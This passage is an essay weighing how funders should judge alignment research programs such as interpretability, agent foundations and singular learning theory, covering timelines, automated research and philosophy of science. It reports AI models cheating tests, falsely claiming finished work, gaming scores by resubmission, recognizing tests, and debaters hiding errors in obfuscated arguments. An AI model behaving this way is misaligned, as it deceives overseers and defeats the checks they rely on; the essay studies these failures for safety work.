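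In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat followed 27 years of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. This is closer to the problem a funder faces, because the data include grants that led to nothing. About 10% of the grants produced a patent directly, and about 30% produced an article that a later patent cited. They found no systematic difference between basic and applied grants in how likely a patent was to cite the work.

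That last result is a reason not to reject a project merely because it is basic. It also suggests that the people who use a finding are mostly not the people who made it, so researchers may be badly placed to name the use themselves. But a citation in a patent doesn't show that any patient recovered, and many patents never lead to a product. On the other hand, the 30% may be too low, because the more recent grants had less time to attract citations. The study also covers only projects that reviewers had already chosen for a health agency. A basic grant there might concern how a cell copies its DNA, with no particular drug in view, but everyone involved knew roughly why it mattered.

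### How much of this applies to alignment

History supports Ngo on one important point, which is that researchers doing basic work usually can't name its eventual use. Even engineers misjudge what they will need. Critics who reject an alignment program only because nobody can describe the exact tool it will produce are asking for a prediction that the inventors of information theory couldn't have made either.

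But the record comes from societies that could benefit from any use. Suppose a discovery has 100 possible uses, each with an independent 1% chance of working out. The chance that at least one works out is about 63%, though the chance for any particular use is still 1%. A government that funds physics can count a new scanner, a better radio or a safer bridge as a success, but an alignment program has to reduce one kind of harm, and a better radio will not help it do that. Interpretability and SLT are better placed than this example suggests, because they study the systems that may be dangerous and their uses are likely to concern those systems. But this also makes their unexpected uses more likely than most to include the kind that worries Dai.

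A national research funder can also pay for thousands of projects and wait for a few to succeed. Alignment has a few programs with perhaps several hundred people in them, so a program that goes in the wrong direction uses up a noticeable share of the field's resources. That makes it more important to compare programs beforehand, even by unreliable methods.

The leaders of the four bodies of work in Hindsight could not predict the application, but they knew the engineers' problems in detail and could say which limits their research might remove. This suggests that asking alignment theorists to name such limits is more reasonable than asking them to predict applications. An interpretability researcher who knows why safety tests fail on models that recognize they are being tested is in a similar position to those leaders, and so is an SLT researcher who knows how reward models go wrong. Agent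 foundations researchers have the most trouble naming such limits, because they hope to help engineers of systems that don't exist yet.

In all of these studies, research took a long time to become useful. Even basic research directed at a known problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, and most of the non-mission research in TRACES was complete 20 years before the resulting products went on sale. A program that began in 2020 and moved at the faster of these speeds would become useful around 2029.

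## How short timelines and automated research change the argument

If theory usually takes a decade or more to become useful, its value depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might arrive before a program that needs decades is finished. The program would then have no effect on how companies build superintelligence, even if all its theorems were true and relevant. This argument weakens the case for all three programs, but it applies least to the parts of interpretability and singular learning theory (SLT) that researchers can already try on existing models.

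### Two forecasts

Geoffrey Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he defended his view that superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. Models are best at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. He expects their skill at fuzzier tasks, such as planning, to lag only a little behind, because companies keep finding better training data for those tasks. He added that superintelligence could take ten years to arrive, and that he hopes it will.

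The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do agree by then, the median date for that agreement is 2050. To meet the definition, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and superintelligence would require even more. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

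Suppose a slow program would do four times as much good as a quick one if it finished in time. A funder should then prefer the slow program if its chance of finishing in time is above 25%. For a program that needs fifteen years, the chance would probably be below 25% on Irving's forecast and easily above it on the panel's. The strength of the deadline argument therefore depends on the forecast, and a funder who is unsure which forecast to believe has a reason to support both kinds of work.

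People can also try to postpone the deadline, which is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to policy. Irving thinks now is the right time to slow down. He points out that even a short pause might let companies use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which they can hardly do in a race. The other option is to speed up the theory.

### A large organization for theory

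Irving is now trying to do that at Resolution, a nonprofit that he and Daniel Murfet founded with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus. They announced it on June 10, 2026 in the post *Sequent*, by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, and changed its name from Sequent to Resolution two weeks later. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Their research areas include SLT, agent foundations and scalable oversight.

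Before anyone trains a superintelligence, the founders want reasons to expect that the good behavior seen in tests will continue in situations nobody can test. Irving distrusts the assumption that it will. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racist statements when answering factual questions but readily wrote horrible poems about race.

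Resolution hopes, among other results, for an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behavior tolerably rare given enough training and data. The founders would prove this under simplifying assumptions, then try to bring real training as close as possible to those assumptions. They don't expect to prove it for neural networks. As with logical induction, the amount required may be more than anyone can provide.

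They admit that no theory nonprofit has yet affected how deep learning works in the most capable systems, and they call the challenges of doing so within two or three years "immense". They say this is partly because small groups can't pay for the engineering and computing that automated research needs.

Resolution has since received a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to others, and the other $52 million depends on both how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. In 2016 it spent far longer reviewing agent foundations and gave $500,000, less than a two-hundredth of Resolution's base. Some of the difference reflects the cost of computing and of salaries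 well above what nonprofits usually pay. The announced conditions concern staff and computing, so an outsider can't learn from them what research result would lead the funder to stop.

### Proofs as a filter

Automated researchers can produce far more claims than people can check, so Resolution's main problem is to tell real progress from apparent progress. Its founders think theory will help because a false claim would have to pass both theoretical and experimental tests. Theorists explain the results of one experiment and predict those of the next, which may prove them wrong. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an informal one is worth hundreds.

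A theoretical check on experimental results helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. Experiments accept all the true claims and 10% of the false ones, which leaves 100 true claims and 90 false ones, so 53% are true. If a theoretical check keeps the true claims and independently lets through 10% of the false ones, 9 false claims remain and the true share rises to 92%. But if half of the 90 false claims depend on a mistaken assumption that the theorists also made, the check misses all 45 of those, and the true share rises only to 67%.

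Irving also argues for automating theory on the grounds that a computer can check a proof. An AI system can try thousands of proofs and immediately learn which ones work, while many experiments need somebody to interpret the result. The founders accept that their theorems will describe toy models, so more experiments will still be useful even after a formal proof.

### Partial successes and obstacles

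Resolution also hopes that a partial success in one area will fill a gap left by another. Debate between AI systems is an example. In the original theory, a judge who can do only quick calculations can verify the answers to much harder problems by following a long enough debate. (These problems make up the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.) That result assumes debaters who can solve such problems. It doesn't show whether training will produce them, or whether they will learn the honest strategy that the theory recommends. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) puts learning at the center of research on scalable oversight for this reason. A theory of learning might show which strategies training can reach, which neither field could work out alone.

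The founders use short timelines to justify a single organization. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will have only about six exchanges. This reasoning is sensible, but combining groups helps only where one area has what another lacks. SLT and agent foundations both lack a developer who uses their results, and combining them won't supply one.

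Findings about obstacles may be useful to developers before a complete theory exists. Irving hopes to tell companies that one training method fails in a simple model of superintelligence while another works, and that they should try the second on their own systems. This finding would affect which method a company chooses, since the opposite finding would favor the first.

Irving's main example is obfuscated arguments. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules, then found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could present a false argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no reason to believe that. Irving thinks the same could happen with any method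 in which AI helps people supervise AI. Companies may not have noticed the problem because current models lose track of the argument after a few turns of debate.

Theorists have made some progress on this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a 2025 version of debate that avoids it when a question divides into parts in a sufficiently stable way. The paper also proposes a further protocol. But Barnes found the problem by experiment, before theorists worked on it. The example shows that knowing about a problem is useful, but it is weaker evidence that theorists will find the next one.

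An obstacle could also persuade people to slow down. The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly because, as they put it, "we might need to yell". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this independence in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. But people may not listen. If a company's own safety team struggles to persuade its board with evidence from inside a real model, a proof about a toy model will probably persuade fewer people.

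### Errors that reviewers miss

A month before the launch, two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped write one of the strongest arguments against relying on automation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers judge whether the next is safe. It concludes that the plan could end with people confidently releasing a dangerous system, even if the AI isn't secretly working against its users.

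Many tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly. One is deciding how much we can infer from an honesty test about a system far more capable than any yet tested. An AI trained on human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will be the ones they miss. Some won't resemble human mistakes. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that lets the model recognize it is being tested. Current models already make cruder errors. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

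Someone must also combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming but share an assumption nobody has noticed. For illustration, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. Ten independent results would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. If the shared assumption makes all ten equivalent to a single result, the chance is still 33%. Treating them as independent would then understate the chance by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were correct within its stated limits.

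Scientists in other fields also make such errors and usually correct them later. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that a substance called the aether carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Developers of a superintelligence, however, may not get a second attempt if they make one.

Resolution cites this work and says it isn't confident that automation will succeed in time. Its second filter answers only part of the objection. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to decide whether the definitions describe the AI system that matters. The founders suspect that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, also sees this step as the bottleneck. He thinks AI can suggest ways to make a vague worry precise but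 can't yet judge whether they capture it, and in March 2026 he expected this to remain true for at least 18 months.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Other researchers would start with empirical work that can be scored. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that a good part of a year's effort brought little progress on the hard, fuzzy tasks. He doesn't think this necessarily rules out automating alignment research.

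The best evidence for this view is an August 2026 experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to reduce ten faults in small open models: agreeing with users' mistakes, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, being deceptive, making unsupported claims, showing social bias, violating privacy, exploiting loopholes in a task and concealing uncertainty.

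For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared the results. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

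so raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 counted as 0.5. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would get 0 overall, which stopped agents from neglecting a benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

On all ten faults, the agents' best method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalize.

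For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each given up to eight hours, proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a person cost $150. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

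Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates its success.

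A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these cases became a reported result. Of the agents' methods for reducing a model's tendency to agree with users, 98% were variations on one technique from the literature, which is the kind of shared assumption that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

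This weakens Irving's argument that theory is the easier kind of research to automate. A good benchmark also gives an agent quick, checkable feedback, and agents here have already used it to reduce faults that developers care about. They have not yet done anything comparable with a theorem about alignment. But Chen and colleagues picked these faults because they are measurable, and they acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize when a fault is new or too rare to have a benchmark. Theorists hope to help with such faults. After this experiment, the case for theory depends more on dangers that nobody can yet test for.

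### What automated mathematics adds

Mathematics offers better support for Resolution's plan. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each advance solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that finding the ten results cost roughly $2,000. People then worked with the model to write up the results.

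In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so someone has to read them, and few people are able to. When the company tried ten research problems in February, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

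A correct proof can also be worth less than it seems. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. A proof checker would have accepted all of these solutions because it doesn't check whether a proof is new.

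These results make it much more plausible that theorists will be able to prove in weeks what used to take years. But Erdős's problems were already stated exactly. In agent foundations, the slow part has been finding the right question, and the manuscripts are little evidence that AI can do that.

### Whether automation moves the deadline too

Automated research helps theorists finish before dangerous AI systems arrive only if it speeds up their work more than it speeds up AI development. Suppose a theory needs twelve years of work and dangerous systems are six years away. If automation makes both kinds of research three times faster, the theory takes four years and the systems arrive in two, so the theory is still two years late.

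Chen and colleagues expect alignment to have a harder time than capabilities, because some alignment faults may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, while developers get quicker feedback on capabilities. Joe Carlsmith is a little more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He notes that many difficulties in checking automated work also slow capabilities research, and that companies will work hard to solve them for commercial reasons.

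One critic, a researcher whose job offer Resolution had withdrawn for unrelated reasons, fears that its plan will advance capabilities, because an automated alignment researcher is very similar to an automated capabilities researcher. Resolution intends to review its work for possible misuse before publishing, but a method for automating research could spread in other ways. The plan would probably still have little effect on the deadline. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that the most capable models are already helping to develop their successors. The companies doing this have far more computing power than Resolution.

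## Which criteria are reasonable for a program without results

Funders of a program like Resolution's have to decide whether to support it years before they can know if it will succeed. Scientists face a similar choice when they pick an unproven idea to work on, and philosophers have advised them about it for more than a century. Much of that advice concerns pursuit-worthiness, which is whether an idea deserves further work, rather than whether anyone should believe it yet.

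### Choosing ideas before anyone can believe them

The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of which hypothesis to test first as a matter of economy. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), he points out that disproving one hypothesis may take several able people their whole working lives. Since there may be far too many hypotheses to test, he advises scientists to start with the simplest, partly because it takes the least effort to eliminate if it is wrong.

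He went further two years later in FromThePage's *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), arguing that if scientists can test one hypothesis in two or three days and another only in a month, they should start with the quick one, even if it seems much less likely. Suppose the quick hypothesis has a 10% chance of being right and takes 3 days to test, while the slow one has a 30% chance and takes 30 days. A researcher who starts with the quick one, and stops if it proves right, will spend an average of 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 days. Starting with the slow one takes an average of 30 + 0.7 × 3, or about 32 days.

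Peirce distrusted judgments of how likely a hypothesis is, because he thought they were mostly subjective. He was more concerned with how much time and money a test takes, and what ideas people might have had if they had used that time and money differently. Taking up a hypothesis only puts it on "our docket of cases to be tried" and doesn't commit anyone to believing it.

*§23. Economy of Research* (2004), an online copy of another of Peirce's texts, gives a rule for dividing a whole research budget. As people learn more about a subject, each further piece of knowledge tends to be worth less and cost more. They should therefore put their effort into the most rewarding study until its returns fall to those of the next best, then pursue both. Nyrup has since developed Peirce's approach into formal decision models.

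The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it. According to von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, he suggested that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is solving problems faster than any of its rivals. Von Eckardt criticizes this rule, and Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, explain one way it can go wrong. General relativity progressed rapidly after 1915, stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, and then revived. If physicists had insisted on a high rate of progress, they would have had to judge the theory unworthy of pursuit during the stagnation.

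Slow progress may just mean that few people are working on a problem. Researchers in agent foundations could fairly say this about their field, but they would still need some reason to expect that more people would speed it up.

Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh a project's expected gains against its costs, as Peirce did. The gains are scientific, such as a theory that explains more, fits the evidence better or connects facts that had seemed unrelated. Competent and impartial judges weigh these gains and costs, and may reasonably disagree. In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (2025), Fischer similarly considers what scientists would learn from an experiment, how likely it is to succeed and whether it is feasible. An alignment program could do well on all these measures without reducing any harm from AI, so its funders also have to ask whether it would lead to a usable method and whether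 that method would change a decision.

### Progressive and degenerating programs

The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) judged whole research programs instead of single theories. On his account, a program has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For Newton's followers, the laws of motion and gravity were the core. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, they kept the laws and looked for another body that might be pulling on it.

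Such a program could survive any failure, so Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, distinguishes progressive programs from degenerating ones. A program is progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. Edmond Halley made one such successful prediction when he used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet last seen in 1682, which reappeared in 1758.

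Lakatos also applied the idea to work that makes no predictions about the world. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Each attempt raised smaller problems, and solving those raised even smaller ones, until Carnap was writing technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. His program looked active because he kept solving problems, but his own work had created many of them. Lakatos accepted a change of problem if the new one was more interesting or important than the old.

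This is a useful test for alignment theory. Researchers who kept reducing the error of sparse autoencoders without knowing what a smaller error would make possible ran some risk of ending up like Carnap. Logical induction is harder to judge. Its designers got most of the properties they wanted without building them in, which is an impressive sign of progress in mathematics. But nobody has brought the theory much closer to applying to trained networks, as it would have to do to make AI safer.

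Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought the approach faced a dilemma. If funders cut off every degenerating program, they will end some that would have recovered, but if the label has no consequences, it is useless as a guide. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that the program explaining IQ differences between groups by environment instead of heredity was degenerating. Thirteen years later, that program took the lead after James Flynn showed that children and grandchildren scored far higher than their genetically similar parents and grandparents, which heredity couldn't explain.

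Lakatos replied to Feyerabend that philosophers should appraise programs, not tell scientists or funders what to do. He asked only that members of a degenerating program admit its failures. His reply leaves funders without the advice they need, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma as still unsolved.

### A decision the result would change

Critics of alignment theory most often ask who would train, release, restrict or fund something differently because of a result. The best argument for asking this is that a finding has no value to a decision-maker who would do the same thing whatever the finding was.

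A critic who asks only which decision a program could affect is too easily satisfied, because anybody can write that a company might delay a release. Anthropic ran its steering test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before a real release decision, but outsiders don't know what result would have changed that decision. Critics would therefore do better to ask for a threshold as well, such as the rate of misbehavior in a pre-release audit at which the developer would hold the model back.

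Even the looser question may be too strict for basic research. The record from Project Hindsight suggests that critics can more reasonably ask which limit of current methods the work might remove.

Researchers can also choose tests that will be useful whatever the outcome. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders was a smaller example. The poor result helped persuade the team to move its researchers to other work, and a good result would have been a reason to keep them working on autoencoders. A negative result is useful in this way only if people would otherwise have kept using the method.

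### Proxy tasks and baselines

A funder can also ask whether a program's methods beat the simplest alternative on a proxy task. This is much easier to check than a prediction about how the program will inform future decisions. The comparison also protects researchers from overestimating their methods, as several groups did with sparse autoencoders until they tried a strong baseline.

A good theory can fail such a comparison for a long time. Duerr and Fischer quote Kuhn's finding that the Copernican model and the older earth-centered model "proved substantially equivalent" at making quantitative predictions. An astronomer who judged them only by accuracy would have had little reason to switch, although Copernicus explained the planets' general motions much more simply. Gao could make a similar argument for ambitious interpretability, since people may understand a network better long before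 they can put that knowledge to use.

Bad work can pass if the task is a poor substitute for the real goal, or if researchers tune their method to the test. The SLT experiment on reward models had the second problem, because the same benchmark supplied both the target and the main score. A hidden benchmark, like the one Chen and colleagues kept from their automated researchers, offers some protection.

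Funders should insist on a baseline when researchers claim to have a usable method. If they claim only to have explained something, a prediction is a fairer test.

### Predictions made in advance

A correct prediction is good evidence for a theory only if people would not have expected the result anyway. *In Pursuit of Resistance* discusses this as Peirce's main recommendation for gathering evidence. Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance of being true, and a result is 90% likely if the theory is true. If the result is 80% likely even when the theory is false, seeing it raises the theory's chance only to about 53%. If it is 10% likely when the theory is false, seeing it raises the theory's chance to 90%.

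SLT has made predictions of both kinds. Many people would have guessed Wang and Murfet's result about induction heads without SLT. Murfet's prediction of stages in training where λ falls while the loss hardly changes was more surprising, so its success is better evidence.

Researchers should also predict why something will happen. Wang and Murfet tried to make networks check the nesting of brackets. Someone who looked only at the score would have counted the result as a success for the theory, but λ did not move as Wang and Murfet intended.

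A funder who relied on this criterion alone would favor some programs whose confirmed predictions are surprising but irrelevant to safety, and would pass over some good theories that take a long time to confirm. Copernicus published his theory that the earth moves around the sun in 1543. If he was right, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year, but instruments weren't good enough to detect the shift until 1838. Mathematical programs may make no predictions about the world at all until somebody connects their theorems to a real system.

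### Conditions for giving up

Karl Popper, whose ideas Lakatos was revising, thought that intellectually honest people specify exactly when they would give up their position. Lakatos thought this was too strict for scientific theories. He thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one, even though they had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit it. If the followers of Copernicus had promised to give up his theory if no one had seen the stars shift by the year 1600, they would have abandoned the right theory because of poor instruments.

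Popper's demand is more reasonable for funding decisions. A funder can stop paying for a program without declaring its theory false, and other people can return to it later. Conditions stated in advance also make it harder for researchers to explain away each disappointment.

The conditions have to apply to the program, not only to its projects and methods. Google DeepMind's team sensibly set time limits for single projects and lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders. But if the members of a program can drop any method and carry on, no result will ever count against the program. A group applying SLT to audits might say, for instance, that it will stop using λ for this purpose if simpler measures keep tracking the importance of a model's components more accurately than λ does. Resolution's announced funding conditions concern staff and computing, so they don't specify any such result.

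### Deadlines

A method that arrives after dangerous AI systems do is too late to make them safer, which is a strong reason to ask when a program will produce useful results. But a strict deadline is a crude criterion, because nobody knows when those systems will arrive.

Suppose a funder thinks dangerous systems have a 40% chance of arriving within three years, a 30% chance between three and ten years from now, and a 30% chance later. A program that needs three years then has a 60% chance of finishing in time, and one that needs ten years has a 30% chance. If both are equally likely to succeed given the time, the slower one is worth choosing when its success would be more than twice as valuable. A funder who rejected every program that takes longer than three years would turn it down even if its success were five times as valuable.

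These estimates also depend on how long researchers say they will need, and those seeking funding have a reason to be optimistic. A funder can also look for useful results along the way, such as the obstacles that Irving hopes to find in training methods.

### The next best use of the same people

For a funder with a fixed budget, what another researcher would add to a program matters more than whether the program has any value. Duerr and Fischer similarly distinguish between comparative and absolute pursuit-worthiness.

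Suppose program A has 200 researchers and a 20% chance of success, and ten more people would raise this to 20.5%. Program B has ten researchers and a 3% chance, and ten more would raise it to 5%. If success would be equally valuable in both, A is the better program, but the next ten people should join B because they would raise its chance of success by more. This is Peirce's rule for dividing a budget. The DeepMind team reasons the same way about ambitious interpretability.

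The comparison is hard to make, because nobody can measure a change from 3% to 5%. It also assumes that people who leave one safety program will move to another, but a mathematician who leaves agent foundations may go to a university or a bank instead.

A funder can also go wrong by evaluating programs one at a time. Peirce noticed that some kinds of information are useful only in combination. Resolution, for example, plans to get the "knobs" from SLT and their settings from research on oversight. If neither is useful without the other, each will look worthless by itself, even if funding both would be an excellent investment.

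Peirce also thought that when kinds of knowledge can replace one another, each deserves less effort. Interpretability and monitoring of a model's written reasoning can partly replace one another. But either may stop working, so a funder has more reason to keep funding both than Peirce's rule suggests.

### Harm through capabilities

A program that lowers the risk from AI can still do more harm than good if it also helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose it has a 10% chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and a 15% chance of raising it by one point through faster progress. On average, it reduces the risk by 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 points. If the chance of raising the risk is 25% instead, the program raises it by an average of 0.05 points.

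Rejecting all research that might be used in this way would be unreasonable, because almost anything true and important about neural networks could help someone improve them. A rule against such research would also favor work with no connection to real systems, since a theorem that nobody can apply can do neither harm nor good. Funders should compare the expected harm with the expected benefit, and with what companies would probably discover anyway.

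### The claim that nothing else could work

Defenders of agent foundations sometimes argue that experiments can't prepare people for a superintelligence, so only theory can. If every other approach had no chance of working, a funder should prefer a program with a 1% chance, however poor its record.

Lakatos gives this argument some support. He held that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", and he thought scientists were often right to keep a troubled theory until they had a replacement. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he probably did not apply this to programs in very bad condition. He seems to have thought people could give up Marxism, for example, without another theory of where capitalism is going.

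Evidence that the alternatives will fail is also not evidence that this program will succeed, because the same difficulty may affect both. If nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligence, theorists can't check their theory against one either. Supporters of any program can argue that the alternatives will fail, so the argument doesn't help a funder choose between programs. The alternatives aren't limited to other technical research, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recognized when it turned to policy.

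### Adding up several routes

Many of these disagreements are about which numbers to use in the same calculation. Suppose one route to safety has three steps. Researchers have a 30% chance of producing a usable method in time. If they do, a developer has a 50% chance of adopting it. If a developer adopts it, the method has a 20% chance of changing a decision in a way that prevents serious harm. The whole route then has a 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3% chance of success.

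If the program has three such routes, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 9%.

Now add a 5% chance that the program will help in some way nobody has foreseen, again independently. The total is

1 − 0.97³ × 0.95 ≈ 13%.

Segerie and Greenblatt mainly dispute the first step for interpretability, because they doubt that researchers can explain large networks well enough. People who expect superintelligence soon would lower the number for that step for any slow program, and skeptics about AI companies and governments would lower the number for the last step. Nanda listed about twenty theories of impact, suggesting that there are far more than three routes. Greenblatt, by contrast, complained that he couldn't think of one good route for SLT. Ngo would dispute the 5% and might raise it above the total for all the named routes.

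Segerie replies to Ngo that anybody can claim unforeseen benefits for any research, and this objection also applies to this calculation. If every program gets the same 5%, the figure is a reason to fund research in general but gives little help in choosing between programs. Ngo needs a reason to give some programs a higher figure, and he offers one by looking for programs that study deep problems and get rapid feedback from experiments. A funder would also have to include unforeseen harms.

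A long list of routes is much less impressive if the routes depend on the same steps. For example, three theories of impact for interpretability might all depend on researchers reliably finding deception inside a large model and on the same company acting on what they find.

| Assumption | Three routes | Twenty routes |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is independent | 9% | 46% |
| All routes share the first step | 8% | 26% |
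| All routes share the first and last steps | 5% | 6% |

In the last row, the two shared steps have a combined chance of 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so adding more routes that rely on both steps can never raise the total above 6%. To exceed that limit, the program would have to make a shared step more likely or find a route that avoids one. An unforeseen use may not be fully independent either, since it probably needs a developer who is willing to act.

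Nobody has good estimates for any of these steps, so 13% is not a reliable forecast. The calculation can help two people find which number they disagree about and what evidence might change it.

### The three programs compared

The criteria conflict, so a funder also needs a way to combine them. In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2022) propose judging research by norms for asking and answering questions, and criticizing researchers who break them, with grant review as one example. Duerr and Fischer object that most projects have drawbacks, so a list of obligations and prohibitions doesn't settle which of two imperfect ones to choose. The objection applies here because none of the three programs would pass every test below.

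| Criterion | Interpretability | Agent foundations | SLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision it would change | Whether to release a model, but Anthropic's steering test had no threshold | None specified; corrigibility may be the best place to look | Which data to train on; no known use in a released model |
| Success against a baseline | Mixed: linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders, but simple steering worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | Corrected a reward model far better than a length baseline, but at best slightly better than SteerRM |
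| Predictions in advance | Mixed: sparse probes did worse on new kinds of prompts, contrary to prediction | Theorems about ideal reasoners, but no confirmed prediction about a trained network | Some successes, including stages where λ falls while the loss hardly changes |
| Conditions for giving up | Google DeepMind limits the time for single projects | MIRI changed course for lack of time, not because of a result | Resolution's announced conditions concern staff and computing |
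| Payoff before a deadline | Developers already use simple methods; complete understanding is far off | MIRI judged alignment research too slow without a halt | A method works on a nine-billion-parameter reward model |
| Next best use of people | Segerie thought the field had too many people | Few people work on it, but Dewey gave a 75% chance that other research was more promising | Greenblatt preferred research with a more direct path |
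| Harm through capabilities | Segerie largely withdrew this objection | Its distance from machine learning is an advantage on Ngo's later view | Resolution plans to review its work for misuse before publishing |
| Nothing else could work | Hubinger thought other ways to detect deception were even harder | Advocates say people can't learn by trial and error from an escaped superintelligence | Advocates say ordinary testing can't give enough assurance |

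Agent foundations looks best in the last three rows, where a program can do fairly well without affecting any real system, and worst in the first three, which require some contact with one. Anyone who funds it is therefore relying mainly on the weakness of the alternatives and on how few people work on it. Those reasons may be good enough for a small program, but they weaken as it grows and becomes less neglected.

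The interpretability column covers two programs: partial methods, such as probes and steering, and complete reverse engineering. Most of the successes came from partial methods, so they provide little support for complete reverse engineering. SLT has a better record of predictions than its small size might suggest, although it is unclear how much its most practical result depends on the theory. For both interpretability and SLT, a developer's use of the methods in a decision with a stated threshold would be more informative than another improvement on a benchmark.

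### What to ask of a researcher, a program and a funder

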